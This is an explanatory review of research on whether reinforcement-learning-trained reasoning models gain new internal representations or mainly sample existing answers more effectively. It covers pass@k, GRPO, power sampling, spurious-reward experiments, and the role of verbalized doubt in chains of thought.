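# Do reasoning models form better internal representations, or only search their possible answers more effectively?

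## What a reasoning model is and what the question asks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is the text between the question and the final answer. It includes calculations, abandoned approaches, checks, and often remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made reasoning models widely known. A common test for these models is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. On the 2024 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

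Researchers agree that such gains are real but disagree about their source. Training may give the model a better internal picture of a problem, or it may leave that picture mostly unchanged and help the model more quickly find answers it could already have produced. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know roughly how a language model computes, how developers turn it into a reasoning model, and how researchers count its successes.

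### How a transformer reads and writes

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component gathers information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward component processes each position on its own. Both add their results to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly rearranged, the token at position i leaves layer l with the vector

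h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of attention and f that of the feed-forward component. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and together they make up its internal representation of the text. A mid-sized model may have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, as in the one that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) dissects. The same work points out a consequence of the design. Attention looks only backwards, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole input. Researchers who want to know what a model has made of a problem therefore tend to look at the last token.

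To write the next token, the model converts the final vector at that last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

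The model appends the new token to the text and runs again on the longer input. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing as a series of states, where each state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the next state adds one token. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout. Later positions can also read vectors that the model computed at earlier ones, but those vectors are determined by the tokens already in the text, so only the draw of each token adds something new.

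Writing out intermediate steps helps a model in two ways. The model runs another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, whereas an answer given immediately has to come from a single pass over the problem. Any intermediate result it writes also becomes part of the input, so every later pass can use it from the first layer onwards.

### Two routes to a reasoning model

Both routes start from a base model, usually one that has only learned to predict text. But the term can also refer to a model that already reasons at length. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) examines two models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, that were produced by further training on such a "base". Even a model that has only been pretrained may have seen machine-written reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the training data of its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained answers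 generated by OpenAI's models.

The first route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers but not the steps leading to them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. In programming, an answer is correct if it passes a set of tests. Some developers add a small reward for proper formatting.

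DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled attempts per question. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier report by the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO's predecessor needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the attempts at the same question. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the "advantage"

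A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. A cap limits each adjustment, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so a wrong turn that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the correction.

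If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that problem. RLVR relies on correct answers that the model happens to find by itself, which is one reason to suspect that it cannot add much that the model didn't already have. This isn't proof, because what the model learns on easier problems may help it solve a harder one later in the run.

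The second route is distillation, in which developers train a weaker model, the student, to predict token by token the solutions that a stronger model, the teacher, has written. The student needs no trial and error of its own, and it can learn from solutions that it would almost never have produced alone. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained its Qwen-based students, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats a comparison from DeepSeek's report, in which a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. This does not show that distillation is better in general, because the distilled model benefits from reinforcement learning done on a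 far larger teacher.

In practice, developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of imitation, then reinforcement learning, then more imitation on filtered samples, then a second round of reinforcement learning. A finding about reasoning models may hold after one of these stages but not another.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual score for a model is pass@1, its chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex and a set of 164 problems to test it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

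If p is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But nobody knows p. One could draw k samples and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. One could also put the observed share of successes in the place of p, but this gives, on average, too low a figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

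pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain only wrong answers. Take a problem that a model solves in 14 of 128 samples. The estimate for k = 1 is 14/128, or 11%, and for k = 10 it is about 70%. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes, the formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same model and that n is reasonably large compared with k.

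Average pass@k over several problems can rank two models one way at small k and the opposite way at large k. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model might solve each on 2% of its attempts. After training, it might solve the first on 60% and never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
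| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

At k = 1, the trained model's score is fifteen times the base model's. But the trained model's score can never exceed 50%, while the base model's keeps rising and overtakes it at k = 35. Real models can behave similarly. Yang describes two AIME 2024 problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 samples each. ProRL, trained from that base, solved one of them in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. Such crossings became central to the debate when Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large k.

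A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still have some chance of solving it. Yang calculates that a model with a one in ten thousand chance per attempt would succeed within 256 attempts only about 2.5% of the time. A model's "reasoning boundary", the set of problems it solves at least once, therefore depends on how many samples one draws. Pass@k is also based on the assumption that someone can recognize the right answer among the k, which Chen and colleagues compare to having an oracle that has seen the tests. A user who asks once and cannot check the reply gets only the pass@1 success rate.

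### Tools for looking inside

Counting answers says little about what happens between the layers. For that, researchers rely mainly on three tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to predict some fact, such as which of four answers to a problem is correct. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new problems, the hidden states contain information about that fact in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the model may not use that information when it writes. The information may also be there when a probe fails, in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

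Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probing method rather than from anything the model has learned. To check for this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, ran the same procedure on a network with random weights. On the easiest multiple-choice version of a logic puzzle, the probe reached 79% accuracy on the pretrained model's hidden states and 43% on the random network's. Always choosing the most common answer gives 40%, so the pretrained model's margin is convincing. On the easiest multiple-choice version of another deduction task, though, the random network reached 57% where guessing gives 25%, so the probing method may account for a good part of the pretrained model's score on that task. The paper's method adjusts some input vectors as well as the classifier, so it can contribute more to the score than a plain probe could.

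With steering, researchers go further and intervene by adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model writes, then observing what changes. If a vector makes the model double back on its reasoning more often, that vector has a causal effect on doubling back. But the model may ordinarily produce the behaviour in some other way, or the vector may have other effects that nobody measured. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that steering works well only once the model has got past formulating the problem, and that steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour.

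A sparse autoencoder lets researchers search hidden states without deciding in advance what to look for, as they must with a probe or a steering vector. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and guess what it represents. A feature that responds to "Wait" might track doubt, the word itself, or the start of a sentence. To find out which, researchers have to intervene on the feature, as in steering. The rebuilt hidden state is an approximation, so the features may omit something the model relies on.

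### What "representation" and "search" can mean

The question whether reasoning models form better representations or only search better uses two ambiguous words.

Whether a reasoning model has better representations than its base model can depend on when the two are compared. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) labels each hidden state by its layer and by the step of writing at which it occurs. Before writing anything, a base model and its trained version have processed exactly the same text. If the trained model's initial representation, meaning its hidden states at that point, contains more information about the solution, the cause must be a lasting change in the weights. Once both models have begun to write, their texts differ, and a better hidden state may simply reflect a better text. The base model might reach a similar state if it were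 given the same words. A trained model could therefore have much better representations at the end of its reasoning without having had better ones at the beginning.

Search also has two meanings. Across attempts, better search means finding a correct answer in fewer samples, as with the first problem in the example above. Within one attempt, it means trying an approach, noticing a difficulty, and going back to try another before committing to an answer. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero began exploring alternatives this way during training. A pass@1 score cannot separate the two. If a base model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, a model that fitted ten such attempts into one chain of thought, and could tell which had worked, would score 18% on a single sample without being any better at each try. However, the ability to tell which attempts worked may itself be learned.

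Better representation and better search are not mutually exclusive. The model computes next-token probabilities from a hidden state, so training that makes good answers more likely will nearly always change hidden states somewhere. The two accounts differ on whether the changed states contain more information about the problem or mostly favour one familiar continuation over another.

### Four accounts

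The first account is that training makes good answers easier to sample but adds none that the base model could not already reach. Yue and colleagues argue this for RLVR but not for distillation. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a second account in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, which is that written reasoning helps chiefly because it states the model's uncertainty in words that later steps can use. Zhang and colleagues give evidence for a third, that the model's internal representation of the problem improves little before it writes and a great deal as it writes. The fourth account is that training teaches new skills. Its supporters can cite work in Hu and colleagues' survey in which models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that were absent from the base model.

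Several of these accounts can be true together. If the base model already expresses doubt now and then, training could make it do so more often, which would fit both the first account and the second. The texts that training makes more likely might also be the ones that build a good internal picture, in which case the first account would describe the outward behavior and the third the internal effects of the same process. The third and fourth are compatible too, since any new skill that training teaches could be that of building this picture. The second and third differ on which words matter, because Kim and colleagues single out expressions of doubt, while the third account emphasizes the content of the reasoning as a whole.

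The first and fourth conflict when they concern the same training run, problems and number of samples, but both may hold across different runs. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when earlier training had taught it the elementary skills, but generalized poorly when that training had consisted of complete worked solutions.

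## The view that training only makes good answers easier to sample

The first of the four accounts, which researchers call sharpening, is that RLVR only raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce. If this is right, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts, and a better way of sampling from it should match the trained model without further training.

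### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six tests, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. The mathematics training started directly from pretrained models, while training in the other two fields started from models that developers had already tuned further. One of these, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, had learned to reason by distillation.

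Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. In mathematics, they could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-p setting limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. The number of attempts, k, went up to 128 on most of the mathematics tests and to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

The trained models led with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for their strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

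To observe the change as it happened, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
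| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised the score at one attempt by 3.2 points but lowered it at 256 attempts by 4.4. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, however, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts with all six reinforcement learning algorithms the team tried. The base model already solves 96% of that test by then, which leaves little room for a difference.

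The trained models lose coverage partly because their output is less random. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their output was as varied as the base models', coverage improved a little but remained below the base models' level.

Average scores do not show whether two models solve the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. Since a wrong argument can end in a right answer, the team also checked solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

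Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, which is that the base model would itself write the trained model's solutions. They tested it with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text. For a solution of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

The team sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME 2024 problems and computed the responses' perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was one half. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resemble what the base model is most likely to write.

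Two problems are a small basis for a general claim. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when a solution includes a step the base model would rarely take. Suppose the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand. Compared with being certain of that token, this raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely.

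Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. But the distilled model had also been trained on different problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *The Invisible Leash?* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on the same dataset, once by imitation of written solutions and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the imitation-trained model with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but far fewer with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). Imitation preserved or raised coverage on all six of their tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

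### Why learning from one's own samples might set a limit

A question on which every attempt fails gives RLVR no correct answer to reward. Wu and colleagues work out what follows from this in an idealized case. Take one question, and let c be the total probability that the base model gives to correct answers. Training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^β, where β stands for the strength of the reward, and then rescales everything so that the probabilities again add up to one. The new chance of a correct answer is

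c′ = e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

If c = 2% and the factor is 100, the chance of a correct answer rises to 67%, but if c = 0 it stays at zero, however strong the reward. Pure sharpening also keeps the correct answers in the same proportions, so if one correct method was ten times as common as another before training, it is still ten times as common afterwards.

The derivation doesn't prove that real training cannot add anything. It considers only outcomes in which impossible answers stay impossible, so that part of the conclusion is an assumption. And c is never exactly zero. The step that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive one, and therefore every finite text too. (A top-p setting can make some texts truly impossible, but that is a choice about sampling and can be switched off.)

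In practice, the number of samples limits what training can reward. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of solving a question, about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. A training run that visits the question a few dozen times will most likely never reward a correct answer. Testing is limited in the same way. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is below about one in 2,700.

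The derivation also treats each question separately, so it does not rule out the possibility that practice on easier questions enables a model to solve a harder one. Supporters of the fourth account cite problems that models solved only after long training.

In the idealized case, the chance of success never falls on any question, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. This is a problem for the simple version of the view, because it means that pure sharpening towards correct answers would not reduce coverage. The losses in real training must have other causes. One plausible cause is that a correct but rare method is missing from most groups and loses probability to the methods that appear in them. Another is that an update that helps with one question does harm on another.

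Wu and colleagues measured such gains and losses question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 samples per question. Their main example is NVIDIA's ProRL, whose base is a distilled model. Out of 3,404 questions, the base and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388, the base alone solved another 175, and ProRL alone solved another 48. Losses outnumbered gains for every model they tested, but for some of the larger ones the difference is small enough to be chance. A Phi-4 model with 14 billion parameters, for example, had 23 losses and 16 gains.

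The overall numbers combine tasks with different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, training sharpened the model without loss. The first version of ProRL succeeded on 96% of first attempts and its base model on 12%, and both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% at one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% at 1,024 attempts.

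### Getting the gain by sampling alone

If a trained model is a sharpened base model, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly. Karan and Du (2025) do this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. A language model gives each complete text x a probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du aim to sample texts in proportion to p(x)^α and find that α = 4 works best. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

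Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it applies the power to each token separately, without accounting for later tokens. Power sampling favours openings that lead to at least one very likely solution. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one solution, so that solution also has a probability of 0.4. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. At the low temperature corresponding to α = 4, the model picks B about 84% of the time, since 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Under the power distribution, B's weight is 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, which is less than A's weight of 0.4⁴, so the model picks A about 61% of the time.

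Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that revises a draft again and again:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
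3. The algorithm accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]), where q(new | old) is the chance that step 2 would turn the old version into the new one. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. After ten rounds of revision, the model adds another block and the process repeats until the solution is complete.

At no point does the method check an answer. Its only guide is how likely the base model finds the text. In their MATH500 runs it had to generate almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du report these accuracies, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, on the programming test HumanEval and on the science test GPQA:

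| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Training with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone yields two thirds of what training achieves, and power sampling raises this to 87%. With many samples per problem, power sampling also keeps the base model's coverage, which GRPO does not. On another model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat GRPO by 10 points on MATH500, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had improved the base model by less than one point.

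Later work made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the repeated revisions with a population of texts that grow in parallel, and runs 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions on the few places where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly there.

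Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that any of these methods actually samples from the power distribution. They find that Karan and Du's algorithm becomes simple hill climbing at high α, accepting a revision more or less whenever it is more likely than the old text. In Power-SMC, 64 texts ended up sharing only six different beginnings. They then tried a much cruder method that generates 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this method scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

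Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution closely. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500, but the base model began giving answers that were far too short. This happened because a shorter text's probability is a product of fewer factors and so tends to be higher. The power distribution itself is therefore a doubtful explanation of what RLVR does. The broader point still holds, because the crude method also used only the base model's own probabilities.

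Harder problems pose a more serious challenge to this view. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of the model they had trained with GRPO. On AIME 2024, ordinary sampling scored 10.0%, power sampling 9.6% and the trained model 23.1%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, close to the 13.3% from always choosing the most likely token, while the trained model scored 22.9%. Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from training.

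Some of this disagreement with Karan and Du comes from the starting point. Their ordinary sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues already sample at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline includes the easiest part of the improvement. The kind of training also differs. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote 671 tokens per MATH500 solution, only slightly more than its base model's 600, whereas training in the newer study doubled the length of AIME solutions from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. A method that selects likely texts tends to produce short ones, so it is poorly suited to imitating a model that has learned to write at length. The sampler also worked badly on long texts, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

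Zhang, Lu and colleagues then had the base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain from training. When they instead used the base model's own most likely token at those positions, after giving it the same first word as the trained model, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

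The base model can write nearly all of a good solution, as the sharpening view predicts, but its probabilities do not reliably identify the right choice at the points that matter. "Sharpening" can mean favoring answers the base model already gives high probability, or favoring answers that a reward has shown to be correct. The first accounts for much of the gain on easier problems but little of it on AIME. The second remains a possible explanation on AIME, and the results of repeated sampling are consistent with it. At 256 attempts, the base model had solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

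### Training on rewards that carry no information

Researchers can also test how much the reward contributes by replacing it with a useless one. Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially when the rewards are random or wrong, as recounted in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin toss, one that gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones, and one that gives 1 to answers matching a particular wrong answer that the model often produces.

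Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any gain from training on them must come from something the model already had. But the effect depends on the model family, and later work offers two explanations. One is that, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), when training caps the size of each update, as GRPO does, random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's output is. That would be an indirect way of lowering the sampling temperature, which by itself raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by nearly 20 points.

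The other explanation for the gains is that the model is recalling answers it has memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces them to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. However, it selects its examples by treating as leaked every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes its conclusion.

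Both explanations are consistent with the sharpening view for Qwen2.5-Math. Contamination would also make the wider evidence less general, because many of the results above come from Qwen2.5 models, often on MATH500. If a base model has seen the answers, it is no surprise that it can produce them in 256 attempts or that a likelihood-based method finds them. A gain from useless rewards shows only that part of the usual gain needs no information from the rewards, so correct rewards may still add to it.

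### The cost in coverage on tasks with tools

Base models may do well on mathematics and code only because pretraining data is full of both. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks that require a model to call tools over several turns, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. It compares 14 base models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families with the finished versions their developers released. The base models got a simple system prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls. On one of the three tests, this help raised the share of tasks they solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%.

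The largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, shows the pattern most clearly. Over 128 attempts at each web-shop task, the base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once but none every time. The finished model solved 26% every time, 30% sometimes and 44% never. It is much more dependable than the base model, but it solved about a third fewer tasks at least once. Larger Gemma base models also caught up with their finished versions in fewer attempts. On the web-shop tasks, the smallest had not caught up after 128 attempts, while the largest did so after about three.

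Oh and colleagues condense such curves into one number. For a budget of K attempts they compute

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K−1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

which measures how much a model gains from retries, relative to how often it fails at first. The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the finished model's. At K = 128 it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. A positive tax need not mean lost coverage, however. If a base model solves a task on 2% of attempts and the finished model on 60%, the tax is about 0.27, although the finished model has lost nothing and merely needs fewer retries. The pass@128 figures are the better evidence of a loss.

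Comparisons of the released models also do not isolate the effect of RLVR. Their developers have not fully disclosed how they trained them, and the training usually includes imitation. For their main comparison, Oh and colleagues also switched off the long reasoning that some of the models can do. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the puzzle game Sokoban with a standard algorithm. Its accuracy at one attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its coverage at 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%.

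They then repeated the training with one change, raising the temperature for puzzles the model kept failing and lowering it for those it had mastered. This time accuracy reached 61.1% and coverage fell only to 69.7%. Much of the coverage lost in the first run was therefore due to how the model sampled its attempts during training.

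## The view that written reasoning mainly puts uncertainty into words

Sharpening describes how training changes the odds of whole answers, but it doesn't explain why the favored answers are so often long and full of remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" On the second account, much of the benefit comes from these remarks. Kim and colleagues argue that a model may register internally that a solution is going wrong, but that later steps can act on this only once the model has written it down. They call such writing epistemic verbalization and regard it as a habit of language that a model can pick up or lose within 800 training examples.

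### Reasoning as self-conditioning

Kim and colleagues mainly consider a model that works alone, without tools or any information beyond the problem. Let Y be the answer, and let the state s_t be the problem plus the first t tokens the model has written. In each state, the model gives every possible answer some probability. The entropy H(Y | s_t) measures how widely that probability spreads. It is 0 if one answer has all of it and 2 bits if four answers have equal shares. The model's own tokens are its only new evidence, which is why Kim and colleagues speak of self-conditioning. The information gain of step t is

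Δ_t = H(Y | s_{t−1}) − H(Y | s_t)

A step that narrows four equally likely answers to two lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so its gain is 1 bit.

Most reasoning steps are procedural, such as calculations and substitutions. If one of them goes wrong without causing a visible contradiction, the next steps may follow logically from the mistake, and nothing in the text prompts the model to go back and check. Kim and colleagues call this silent divergence and consider it the main way ordinary language models fail.

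Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They had GPT-5 examine wrong solutions to competition problems, and it found "reasoning collapse" in 58% of those from the five Qwen models with full counts. But they told GPT-5 to look for repetition, changes of topic, incoherence, endless loops and invented facts. Those criteria cover an obvious failure, such as repeating the same sentence hundreds of times, but miss the clearest case of silent divergence, a solution that makes an early sign error and otherwise proceeds sensibly.

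Kim and colleagues also distinguish reactive self-correction, in which a model responds to an explicit error, from proactive self-correction, in which it questions an earlier step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. In one reactive correction, a distilled model calculated a negative length and wrote "Wait, negative length? That can't be." Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find solutions that began wrongly, changed course and ended correctly. In six models without long reasoning, fewer than 1% of solutions fitted this pattern, and 108 of the 124 corrections were reactive. Four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755 such solutions. Proactive corrections made up 22% to 35% of these, so most successful corrections still followed a visible error.

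Proactive doubt is also usually unnecessary. In a sample of 80 solutions per reasoning model, the models were on a wrong path in an average of only 24.4% of the cases where they expressed such doubt. Kim and colleagues reply that a noisy signal is still useful where there would otherwise be none. Whether this signal is useful depends on how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt. If that figure was also about 24%, the doubts carried no information about whether something was wrong, but if it was 5%, they carried a good deal.

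### What the convergence proof assumes

Kim and colleagues offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to bring the entropy down. They assume that, as long as the entropy is above some threshold η, each expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ. They also assume that the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at every step. The entropy then falls by at least ρδ per step on average, which limits the expected number of steps τ until it reaches the threshold:

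E[τ] ≤ (E[H_0] − η) / (ρδ)

Suppose the entropy starts at 3 bits, the threshold is 0.5 bits, one token in 50 expresses doubt, and each such token removes at least 0.1 bits. The bound is then 2.5 / (0.02 × 0.1), or 1,250 tokens. (Strictly, the numerator should be E[H_0], because the last reduction may carry the entropy well below the threshold. That would make it 1,500 tokens.)

The first assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The same proof would work for the word "therefore" if one assumed that every "therefore" lowered the entropy by δ. So the proof gives no reason to think that doubt is special, and the assumption needs separate evidence.

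The proof also assumes that no step raises the entropy, which rules out some of the most useful doubts. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one. A doubt that moves it to 50% each is an improvement, but it raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A model can also reach zero entropy by becoming certain of the wrong answer, so the proof is about whether a model becomes certain, not whether it becomes correct.

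### Adding doubt and taking it away

The experiments support this view better than the proof does. Kim and colleagues collected failed solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three mathematics tests. They cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and let the model continue four times. In some conditions they first inserted a cue such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." As a baseline, they inserted nothing, since a new attempt sometimes succeeds anyway. With the cues, the model reached a correct answer for around 15% of the failed solutions. At the 90% mark, the baseline almost never succeeded, and the cues helped most compared with it.

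No cue identified the mistake, so the models could find a better answer without help locating it. However, the baseline contained no inserted text. A model that has nearly finished normally gives its answer and stops, so a neutral phrase that made it keep writing might also have helped. The experiment also added doubt only to solutions already known to be wrong, while in ordinary use the same cue could lead a model to abandon a right answer.

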